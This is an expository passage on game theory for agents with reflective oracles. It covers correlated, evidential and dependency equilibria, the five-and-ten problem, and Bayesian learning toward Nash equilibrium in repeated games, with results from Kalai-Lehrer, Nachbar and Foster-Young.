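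Ordinary reflective oracles don't form a convex set. For the self-confirming machine M = O(M, 0.5), the oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Averaging the first two gives 1/4, which is not allowed. Nash equilibria have the same problem. If we average the drivers' strategies in the two pure equilibria of Chicken, each swerves half the time, but then going straight has an expected payoff of only 1.5, less than swerving, so both would rather swerve.

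Convexity matters when we ask how the equilibrium changes as the game changes. In the Stag Hunt where a joint stag hunt pays each hunter 4, suppose a hare is worth h instead of 3. If h is negative, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hunt the stag. If h is above 4, the only one is for both to hunt hares. If h is between 0 and 4, both of these are equilibria, and so is each hunting the stag with probability h/4.

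Suppose a rule picks one Nash equilibrium for each value of h. As h rises from below 0 to above 4, the rule must switch from the stag to hares. The three equilibria stay apart for every h between 0 and 4, so the rule can't move gradually from one to another there. If it picks the stag throughout that range, it jumps at h = 4. If it picks hares, it jumps at h = 0. If it picks the mixed equilibrium, it jumps at both points, because that equilibrium approaches hares as h falls to 0 and the stag as h rises to 4. So no continuous rule takes a game's payoffs to one of its Nash equilibria.

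A single player's best action also jumps when two payoffs cross, but every mixture of the two actions is optimal at the crossing, so the set of optimal strategies has no gap. Letting players be slightly suboptimal smooths out this jump but not the one in the Stag Hunt. A correlated equilibrium can remove the jump in the Stag Hunt. For h between 0 and 4, the oracle can send both hunters after the stag with probability 1 − h/4 and both after hares otherwise, so the probability of hunting the stag falls gradually from 1 to 0 as h rises.

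As the payoffs vary, the set of correlated equilibria meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem because it is never empty, always convex, and closed under limits. The same is true of reflective oracle distributions when their queries vary continuously. This could help agents reason about how their policies affect which equilibrium they play. Correlated equilibria are also easier to find than Nash equilibria because they are defined by linear conditions, which linear programming can solve.

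### Treating one's own action as evidence

Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the player infers from the oracle's answer. Cooperation requires asking the oracle a different question, in which the player's expectations about the others depend on which action the player is considering.

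In a two-player game, let a be an action one player takes, a′ an alternative, b the other player's action, and u the payoff. In each kind of equilibrium, the first average below must be at least as high as the second.

| Equilibrium | Average payoff from a | Average payoff from a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Nash | u(a, b), weighted by P(b) | u(a′, b), weighted by P(b) |
| Correlated | u(a, b), weighted by P(b given a) | u(a′, b), weighted by P(b given a) |
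| Evidential | u(a, b), weighted by P(b given a) | u(a′, b), weighted by P(b given a′) |

If the two players' actions are independent and each action has positive probability, the three sets of weights are the same and all three conditions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

The evidential condition also came from the workshop. Its definition uses limits because P(b given a′) is undefined if the player never takes a′. In an ε-evidential equilibrium, players take actions with the highest conditional expected payoff except with a small probability ε. An evidential equilibrium is a limit of ε-evidential equilibria as ε goes to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the players defect together with probability ε and cooperate together otherwise. A player's conditional expected payoff is then 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperating is optimal. As ε goes to zero, the probability of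 mutual cooperation goes to one, so mutual cooperation is an evidential equilibrium.

A commenter on the *MIRIx Stanford report* pointed out that this definition is easy to satisfy. An outcome qualifies if, for each other action a player might take, some action by the opponent would leave the player no better off, because we can let each deviation be a sign of that opposing action. Suppose two players divide $10 by each demanding a whole number of dollars from $1 to $10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $10. Both demanding $1 is an evidential equilibrium, because each may believe that asking for more would be a sign that the other is demanding $10.

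The reply conceded that the definition was probably wrong. It suggested requiring optimal play in distributions where every outcome has positive probability, and then taking limits of those distributions. A later edit withdrew this suggestion too. The suggestion fails when an agent chooses between $5 and $10, because an optimal agent can't give both options positive probability, so no such distribution exists.

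### Conditional oracles and the five-and-ten problem

An evidential agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can also choose wrongly between $5 and $10, which is known as the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent always takes the $5. It needs to know its expected payoff given that it takes the $10, but this is undefined because it never does so. Any estimate is therefore consistent, including one below $5, and an agent with such an estimate never finds out that it is wrong. A causal agent avoids the problem by simulating both actions.

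The bad estimate is unstable, however. If the agent had any chance at all of taking the $10, the conditional expectation would be exactly $10. Conditional oracles use this fact. A conditional oracle takes four machines and answers whether

P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1).

An evidential agent uses m₁ and m₂ to represent a good outcome, and n₁ and n₂ to represent its two possible actions. As with correlated equilibrium, all programs share one oracle drawn from a distribution D.

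The new requirement is that D be a limit of correct answers about nearby distributions. More exactly, there are distributions D₁, D₂, and so on that approach D and give every possible oracle some probability. For each Dₖ there is a distribution D′ₖ that answers every query about Dₖ correctly, and these also approach D. (The full definition allows averages of such limits, so that a fixed-point theorem can guarantee that a suitable D exists.)

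Every Dₖ gives the agent some chance of taking each bill, so the correct comparison is always $10 against $5. Each D′ₖ therefore answers "$10" with certainty, and so does D. As in trembling-hand perfection, small mistakes rule out the bad solution. The mistakes occur only in Dₖ, not in the answers about it, so the agent doesn't have to be indifferent between the bills.

The method works less well with more than two actions, because the agent then makes a chain of two-way choices, and one step can respond to an empty threat by another. Suppose the first step chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. In the nearby distributions, the second step might rarely choose 1, and the first step might take 0 in 60% of those cases. The expected payoff given that the second step chooses 1 is then only 0.4, so 1/2 looks better. In the limit, the first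 step always passes control and the second always chooses 1/2.

### Dependency equilibria

When agents with a conditional oracle play a game and every combination of actions has positive probability, each player must expect the same payoff from every action, conditional on taking it. If one action were better, the oracle would always return it, and the others would have probability zero. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) uses the same condition to define dependency equilibria. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had introduced the idea, without oracles, to justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

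In Chicken, swerving always pays 2, so going straight must also pay 2 on average. This requires that when one driver goes straight, the other swerves with probability 2/3. If the drivers crash with probability d, each goes straight alone with probability 2d, and both swerve with probability 1 − 5d. Every d between 0 and 1/5 gives a dependency equilibrium that pays each driver 2. Setting d = 1/9 gives the mixed Nash equilibrium, and as d approaches 0, the probability that both drivers swerve approaches 1.

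Some correlated equilibria are not dependency equilibria, and vice versa. The correlated equilibrium with probability 1/3 on each outcome other than the crash is not a dependency equilibrium. Under it, a driver who goes straight always gets 3, so an evidential driver would never swerve. "Both always swerve" is a dependency equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, since a driver told to swerve would rather go straight.

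*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) uses limits to cover actions with probability zero. A distribution is a dependency equilibrium if it is the limit of strictly positive distributions in which each action that keeps a positive probability does at least as well, in the limit, as any alternative. In Spohn's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The highest equal payoff for the two players is 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium, 21/4 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

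Spohn also proves that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, the players almost always play the better outcome and otherwise play the Nash equilibrium. A player who considers deviating then treats the deviation as a sign that the other player is playing the Nash equilibrium, where no action gives more than the equilibrium payoff. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends this result to players with private information. But Spohn's result also implies that the two players can each demand only $1 in a dependency equilibrium, because both demanding $10 is a Nash equilibrium in which neither gets anything.

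There are therefore many more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. Portakal and Sturmfels show that dependency equilibria usually lie on curves or higher-dimensional surfaces instead of forming a finite list. For three players with two actions each, the surface has four dimensions. Allowing actions to count as evidence makes cooperation possible, but it also makes the players' behavior much harder to predict.

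Spohn had set the idea aside for many years because it seemed to require a causal loop in which each player's action depends on the other's. In the 2007 paper, he answers that a common cause can connect both players' decisions without either causing the other. Players can keep this connection and cooperate, or break it and defect. The usual causal objection, that a player would gain 1 by switching to defection, still applies.

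### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent's action can be evidence about other players simply because the agent is unsure what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents that learn. Each agent assigns probabilities to "universes", which are complete descriptions of how the agent and everything around it behave. The players act independently within each universe, but the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so its own action can give it information about the others.

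One example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies that care only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a random policy would have taken the actions seen so far. As long as the two have always acted alike, the probability that the other is a copy is

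α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Cooperating gains 1 if the other agent is a copy and loses 1 if not, so the agent cooperates when the probability that the other is a copy is above one half. With α = 0.2, both defect at first, when m is 1. If m falls to 0.2 as they keep acting alike, the probability rises to about 0.56 and they cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect have a prior weight of 0.3, m never falls below 0.3 while they defect, so they never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

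Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* in repeated games if the agents' beliefs give the true universe some weight and never rule out any of their own actions. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including what its own action indicates about the others, and those beliefs correctly predict actual play. To make such predictions possible for a wide class of agents, they construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a predictor that can make predictions about universes containing agents that use it.

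In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents share an assumption about how their policies are related, instead of each holding private beliefs about what a deviation would indicate. If they assume that the others' policies would stay the same when one agent deviates, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If they assume that copies always act alike, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

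In a one-shot game, the assumption affects only actions that a player never takes. The agents actually choose independently, so an action that a player sometimes takes is no evidence about what the other players do. An embedded equilibrium in which every action has positive probability is therefore a Nash equilibrium. This excludes most of the dependency equilibria in Chicken. Meulemans and colleagues recover these by adding a device that sends the players correlated messages.

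Beliefs about actions that nobody takes are also hard to correct. If agents have to learn their rewards as well as each other's behaviour, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, because each agent may believe that any deviation would be disastrous. The same is true of the subjective version of Nash equilibrium. In that setting, even a causal agent can learn to cooperate with its copy if it wrongly believes that its environment copies whatever it does.

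## Repeated games and players who must learn about each other

Agents who play a one-shot game with a reflective oracle already have each other's programs, so they have nothing to learn. Most players meet more than once and have to infer the others' strategies from their actions. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the theory to games that go on forever, whether or not the players know each other's strategies.

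### Known strategies in a long game

In a long game, a strategy gives the probability of each action after every history, the record of what the player has done and seen so far. Players usually care less about later payoffs. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a payoff t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as one in the current round. Dividing the weighted total of the payoffs by the sum of the weights keeps it between 0 and 1.

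After each history, a player makes the same comparison query as in a one-shot game. The value of an action here is the player's expected payoff from taking it and playing optimally afterwards, given the other players' strategies.

The comparison machine can only estimate these values. It uses binary search to estimate how likely the opponents are to take each action, and looks ahead far enough that the remaining rounds hardly matter. With γ = 0.9, the rounds after the next 50 carry about half a percent of the total weight. To output 1 with exactly the right probability, the machine draws a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and refines its estimate until it can determine which is larger.

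Each player's optimal strategy depends on everyone else's. Wyeth and colleagues describe a procedure that takes all the players' programs and returns a best response for one of them. Kleene's recursion theorem lets them apply this procedure to the programs it defines. The resulting strategies are best responses to one another, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain best responses after every history, including those that never occur. In the earlier ultimatum game, the responder decided in advance whether to accept $1, and the oracle could answer "refuse" because the offer never came. If the responder instead decides after seeing the offer, accepting $1 is worth 0.1 and refusing is worth 0. The comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle must answer "accept", even if nobody offers $1. The proposer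 therefore offers $1.

Repetition also allows best-response agents to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, suppose the oracle makes both players cooperate until one of them defects, and defect forever after that. Let action 1 be defecting, and divide the payoffs by 3 as before.

| History | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Probability that the machine outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
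| Nobody has defected | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| Someone has defected | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.517 |

The oracle's answers are correct in both rows. A player who defects first gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, so the players can keep cooperating if γ is at least one half. An oracle that makes both players defect after every history is also correct, because the second row then always applies.

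### What players have to believe in order to learn

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. Players start with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule, and play a best response to their beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if these beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

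Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, however small. Suppose your strategy is deterministic and I give it a probability of 1/1024. Each time you take an action that I gave a 50% chance, Bayes' rule doubles the probability I give your strategy. This can happen at most ten times, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

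The difficulty is that each player's strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs. We therefore need a class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until someone defects, and defects from then on. If I am patient and expect you to start defecting in round 10, my best response is to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the class. Two such players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever. But Leike and colleagues note that if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last action, the best response may lie outside the class.

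Larger classes usually fail for a similar reason. Suppose two players of Matching Pennies each believe that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If player 1 initially thought heads and tails equally likely and has since seen more heads than tails, player 1 shows heads for certain. Player 1's action therefore depends on the history, a possibility that player 2 had ruled out. Nachbar (2003) remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

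Allowing every computable strategy does not solve this, because no computable predictor can predict all of them. If every strategy is allowed, computable or not, there are too many for any prior to give each one a positive probability. A class containing just one strategy for each player, taken from an equilibrium, meets the condition, but then the players have nothing to learn.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence that clarifies the role of this assumption. In its more general form, the assumption requires players to agree on which events are possible, and they argued that this casts doubt on the relevance of Kalai and Lehrer's result.

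### How a reflective oracle supplies a grain of truth

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

The proof lists all oracle machines, some of which may run forever. No program can reliably remove those machines from the list, but a reflective oracle of the stricter kind answers as if each machine had definite output probabilities, so every machine on the list defines a strategy.

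The next step is to construct a single strategy, ζ, that acts as a weighted mixture of all the others. For every strategy π in the class, there is a positive number c such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects ζ from an opponent therefore gives the opponent's actual strategy at least a small weight. If the mixture's weights add up to less than 1, as weights based on program length usually do, the program for ζ refers to itself and uses the oracle to fill in the missing probability.

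The last step is to show that best responses are also in the class. Since an oracle machine can compute ζ, it can also estimate the value of each action against opponents who play ζ. The comparison query then gives a best response, which is therefore in the class. If all players use the same oracle, every other player has already given this strategy a positive weight.

Kusum explains that a deterministic oracle would not be enough, because no predictor computable with such an oracle covers every source computable with it. Meulemans and colleagues' alternative oracle also supplies a grain of truth.

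Wyeth and colleagues can now apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The theorem then implies that, with probability 1, for every positive ε there is a round after which the players' behaviour is within ε of the behaviour in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or know that the others are Bayesian.

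The theorem applies only if each opponent's whole strategy is in the class. Kusum's 2026 follow-up suggests that players could still learn something about opponents whose strategies are not. It shows that a similar mixture can learn a rule such as "every second digit repeats the one before", even if nothing in the class describes the remaining digits. But the result is about predicting sequences, and Kusum does not apply it to games.

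### Matching Pennies with impatient players

If both players of repeated Matching Pennies have the same discount factor, each shows heads half the time in equilibrium. The convergence theorem only guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium, and what it implies for a single round depends on how patient the players are.

Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p in the current round. Player 2 can choose the better side now and toss a fair coin in every later round, which gives player 2 a total of

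1/2 + (1 − γ)|p − 1/2|.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, player 2 must get within ε of this amount. Player 1 must get at least 1/2 − ε, since tossing a fair coin throughout guarantees 1/2. The two totals add up to 1, so

|p − 1/2| ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, p is between about 0.48 and 0.52. With γ = 0.9, p can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, because one round then matters much less to the total. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use players with a discount factor γ close to 0, who end up mixing almost evenly.

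This mixing still depends on exact ties between the two actions. If these ties stopped occurring, each player would take definite actions, and the other would learn to predict and exploit them.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players who optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. His later paper extended this to players who randomise and only approximately optimise. As Wyeth and colleagues present the result, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions in such games:

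- **Learnability:** Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** The class contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
- **Purity:** For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy that always takes an action to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
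- **Consistency:** Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

The games include Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. Nachbar's proof relies on what he calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic strategy player 1 might use in Matching Pennies, caution and symmetry imply that player 2 has a strategy that predicts player 1's next action and shows the opposite side. Player 1 would lose every round and, by learnability, come to expect this. Tossing a coin would then be better, so player 1's strategy cannot be a best response to beliefs that allow this learning.

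Purity extends the argument to randomised strategies. If a randomised strategy is nearly optimal, the actions it often takes must be almost equally good. A deterministic strategy that takes only those actions would then also be nearly optimal, but the evil twin argument rules that out.

The class based on a reflective oracle meets the other conditions but not purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy for a player who has two actions, 0 and 1. In round t, after history h, it takes the action

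1 − O(Tₜ, h, 1/2),

where Tₜ is the t-th machine on the list. If Tₜ is deterministic, the oracle reports the action that Tₜ would take, and the strategy takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, so each of them takes an action in some round that this strategy never takes. None of them can be the deterministic strategy that purity requires.

The strategy is also on the list. When the list reaches the strategy's own entry, the strategy becomes the liar machine, so it must take each action with probability one half.

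Nachbar defends purity by arguing that a cautious player who considers a randomising strategy possible should also consider a simpler, deterministic version possible. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, which can estimate the randomising strategy's probabilities and take a likely action. An oracle machine can use the same method, but its estimates depend on the oracle's answers, which may be random. It might still randomise, taking action 0 on one run and action 1 on another. The class therefore does not leave out a simple strategy that its machines could easily carry out.

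Nachbar also concludes that beliefs that are both learnable and consistent must include some kind of equilibrium assumption. Here, that assumption is in the oracle, whose answers must be correct about all the players at once.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, avoids Nachbar's result without an oracle. He shows that convergence requires only that players can learn optimal strategies, not every strategy they consider possible. This weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

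### Random payoffs

Foster and Young (2001) raised a different difficulty in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their example, two people play Matching Pennies for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. If both players predict each other well, at least one must be randomising, which a rational player does only when both choices have exactly the same expected payoff.

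To see why this is unlikely, suppose player 1 gets 1 + ω for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The bonus ω is a small random number from a continuous range, drawn once before play begins, and only player 1 knows it. If player 1 cares only about the current round and expects heads with probability q, the actions tie only when (1 + ω)q = 1 − q, or

ω = (1 − 2q)/q.

For q = 0.48, a tie requires a bonus of exactly 1/12. Each finite history leads to one forecast, and each forecast produces a tie for only one value of ω. There are countably many finite histories, so the probability of drawing a bonus that ever produces a tie is zero.

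Foster and Young extended this argument to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers small random changes to the payoffs of any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any prior beliefs and any rule for learning from observed actions. An observer might still see a regular pattern. For example, if both players best respond to the other's past frequencies in Matching Pennies, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium even though they keep predicting each other badly.

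Wyeth and colleagues reply that players in their model cannot have arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. Their class of strategies is countable, and oracle machines can compute almost none of the numbers in a continuous range. They also argue that the oracle can create exact ties. The mixture ζ includes machines that may never stop, and how the oracle fills in their missing probabilities affects the players' forecasts.

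The restriction on payoffs answers the objection, but the argument about ties alone does not. Foster and Young assume that a player's forecasts cannot depend on the other's private payoffs. If we fix the oracle before drawing the bonus, the forecast after each history is a fixed number. A different oracle could change which bonuses produce ties, but there would still be only countably many. To produce a tie when the bonus is a typical real number, we would have to choose the oracle after drawing the bonus, and its answers would then reveal private information.

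One oracle can work for all computable payoffs. Suppose player 1 has one of a million possible bonuses. The forecast after a given history can produce a tie for only one of them, but player 1's bonus affects how often player 2 shows heads in equilibrium, so different bonuses lead to different histories. A long history can therefore make one bonus almost certain, and the forecast can produce a tie for that one. If the bonus can be any number in a continuous range, no finite history can identify it exactly.

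The two theorems are therefore compatible. If we round each bonus to the nearest billionth, Wyeth and colleagues' theorem applies to every possible draw. But it gives no limit on how long the players need to learn, and Foster and Young's result suggests that learning would take longer with finer rounding.

### Players who do not know the game

Players may also have to learn what game they are in, or even that there are other players. In this case a grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players. Leike and colleagues give an example from repeated Matching Pennies in which player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every round by learning the other's pattern and responding to it.

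Neither player deviates from their usual behaviour, because each gives a high probability to a world in which any deviation leads to a payoff of 0 forever. They also give some probability to the truth, but both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the players do not deviate, so the evidence never favours one over the other. Each player therefore continues to expect a lower payoff from deviating and never tests that belief.

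Thompson sampling makes players test such beliefs. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, rather than averaging over all of them, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis over a number of rounds. The player then updates the probabilities and draws again. The rounds between draws must cover most of the discounted future. With γ = 0.9, for example, 22 rounds cover 90% of it and 44 cover 99%.

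In the example above, suppose player 2 assigns probability 1/1000 to the truth and almost all the rest to the punishing world. After about a thousand draws on average, player 2 draws the truth and tries showing tails. The first win after that disproves the hypothesis that deviating leads to a payoff of 0 forever.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling, then for every positive ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The game need not consist of identical rounds. The players start with hypotheses about every environment an oracle machine can describe. The prior probabilities they assign to these hypotheses must add up to 1, and an oracle machine must be able to estimate them. Since some reflective oracles can be approximated in the limit, so can these strategies.

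Leike and colleagues had already stated this result and the one about subgame perfect equilibrium in 2016. They also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle in known repeated games. According to the 2025 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier one, they neither proved this claim nor constructed the required class of strategies. The main addition in 2025 is therefore the convergence theorem for Bayesian players who know the game. The 2025 paper also extends the proofs to more than two actions and drops the earlier requirement that players know the others are Bayesian.

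Players who use Thompson sampling do not generally reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, because they cannot learn how others would act in situations that never arise. Their strategies are also nearly optimal only from the current history onwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who tries defecting against an opponent who never forgives will get at most 1 in every later round. Defecting from then on is a best response, but the player can no longer get 2 per round by cooperating.

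## What the theorem assumes, and how it compares with other grounds for Nash equilibrium

Best-response agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, but the proof needs assumptions about the oracle, the agents' knowledge and their world. Game theorists have given other reasons to expect an equilibrium, based on different assumptions.

### What the proof needs

Each agent is rational because its code always takes the action that the oracle names. The theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues also assumes the following:

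| Assumption | What it does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents consult the same oracle | Each comparison machine gets the answers that the other agents really get | Agents play their parts of different equilibria |
| Each agent has an accurate world program, including the other agents' exact code | Each query is about the game that the agents really play | An agent responds to opponents who do not exist |
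| Separate oracle calls are independent | Each agent faces the others' strategies as independent mixtures | Both drivers in Chicken go straight too often |
| The causal model W<sub>i</sub>(a) changes only agent i's output | The others' strategies stay fixed, as the definition of a best response requires | Copies may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| The world program stops whatever the agents do | Each comparison machine has a definite probability of outputting 1 | The oracle may give either answer |

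The theorem assumes that every agent has the same world program, but the proof also works if the agents disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they have each other's exact code. Suppose hunter 1 thinks a hare is worth 3, hunter 2 thinks it is worth 3.5, and each hunter's code contains that hunter's estimate. They then play an equilibrium of the game in which a hare pays 3 to hunter 1 and 3.5 to hunter 2.

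Mistakes about the other agents' code are more serious. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies wrongly believes that player 2 is a machine that shows heads with probability 0.7. Player 1's comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so player 1 always shows heads. If player 2 has player 1's real code, player 2 always shows tails and wins every time. Player 1 loses even though the oracle answers both queries correctly, because player 1's query was about the wrong opponent.

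To see why the programs have to stop, suppose action 0 has utility 0.5. Action 1 has utility 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the simulation runs forever. The comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.6. Even under the definition extended to such machines, the oracle can give either answer at a threshold of one half.

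### Two hunters with different oracles

The assumption that the players share an oracle is the hardest to defend. In the Stag Hunt where hunting stag together pays each hunter 4 and hunting hare pays 3, some reflective oracles make both hunters choose stag and others make both choose hare. If hunter 1 has an oracle of the first kind and hunter 2 has one of the second, hunter 1 chooses stag and hunter 2 chooses hare, even though each has the other's exact code and an accurate description of the game.

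| | Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hunter's oracle implies that both will do | Hunt the stag | Hunt hares |
| Probability that the comparison machine outputs 1 with this oracle | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| The same probability, given what the other hunter really does | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Payoff | 0 | 3 |
| Payoff from switching alone | 3 | 4 |

Each oracle is reflective for the programs that use it, but hunter 1 hunts stag while hunter 2 hunts hare. This is not an equilibrium, because either hunter would gain by switching alone. Hunter 1's comparison machine runs hunter 2's code with hunter 1's oracle, so it simulates a hunter 2 who hunts stag. The real hunter 2 runs the same code with a different oracle and hunts hare.

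Such a mismatch is harmless in Matching Pennies, because every reflective oracle leads to the same equilibrium. It is also harmless in other two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. In bargaining, it can leave both players with nothing. For example, if two players are dividing $10, player 1 may demand $5 under one oracle while player 2 demands $9.99 under another, and the demands add up to $14.99.

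The players can use separate oracles. If every program can consult both oracles, and each oracle is correct about all such programs, then hunter 1's comparison machine can run hunter 2's code with hunter 2's own oracle, and the theorem still holds. But the two oracles must give the same answer to every query except ties, where the definition leaves the answer open. Wyeth and colleagues similarly note that if each player had a separate oracle, the oracles would have to answer queries about one another consistently.

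They find a shared oracle hard to justify for players in general, but sensible for a single agent that must predict both its own future actions and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one cognitive architecture. They also argue that people should model others as having roughly their own computing power. Any real chain of "I think that you think" has to end somewhere, they argue, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it ends.

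Some reflective oracles can be approximated by an algorithm, so two players who ran the same algorithm would approach the same oracle. However, they would first have to choose the same algorithm, which is another coordination problem.

### Why rationality alone is not enough

Players need not play a Nash equilibrium even if all are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed separately in 1984 that this common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' strategies, where that belief assigns probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on. *Ontological Foundation of Nash Equilibrium* (Pelosse, 2011) takes this result as a starting point.

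The outcome in which hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare meets this condition. Hunter 1 expects hunter 2 to hunt stag and to expect stag in return, while hunter 2 expects hunter 1 to hunt hare and to expect hare in return. Both are rational at every step of this reasoning, but at least one of them is wrong about the other.

Rationalizable strategies need not belong to any equilibrium at all. Suppose we add a third action, passing, to Matching Pennies.

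| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Player 1: pass** | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is for both to pass. Player 1 would show heads only if player 2 showed heads at least 60% of the time. Player 2 would do that only if player 1 showed tails at least 60% of the time, which player 1 would do only if player 2 showed tails at least 60% of the time. But player 2 can't show both heads and tails at least 60% of the time.

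Yet showing heads is rationalizable for player 1, who may expect player 2 to show heads. Player 2 would show heads if they expected player 1 to show tails. Player 1 would show tails if they expected player 2 to show tails, and player 2 would show tails if they expected player 1 to show heads. This brings the chain back to player 1 showing heads, and each action in it is a best response to the action expected of the other player. Rational players might therefore both show heads, leaving player 2 with 0.

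Under any reflective oracle, both players pass, even if their oracles differ. A reflective oracle rules out an agent expecting a program to take an action that the program would not take with that oracle. Agents with different oracles therefore each play their part of some equilibrium, though not necessarily the same one. This is a stronger guarantee than common knowledge of rationality provides, but weaker than Nash equilibrium.

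Pelosse reaches a similar position without an oracle. In his model, players start with no beliefs about each other and form them by looking for a consistent set of strategies. Each player arrives at a Nash equilibrium in their own mind, but their actual play is an equilibrium only if they all arrive at the same one.

### What players must know about each other's beliefs

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players would have to know for an equilibrium to follow. They first observed that if each player is rational and knows their own payoffs and the others' strategies, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest.

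Their main results treat a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about a player's action. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over what the others will do. Something is mutually known if everyone knows it, and commonly known if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are mutually known.

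To prove the theorem, suppose player 2 thinks player 1 might take a certain action. Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational, so that action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture. The same argument applies with the players swapped. The hunters with different oracles don't meet the theorem's assumptions because hunter 1 wrongly thinks that hunter 2 expects a stag hunt. If hunter 1 knew that hunter 2 expected hares, hunter 1 would expect hares too.

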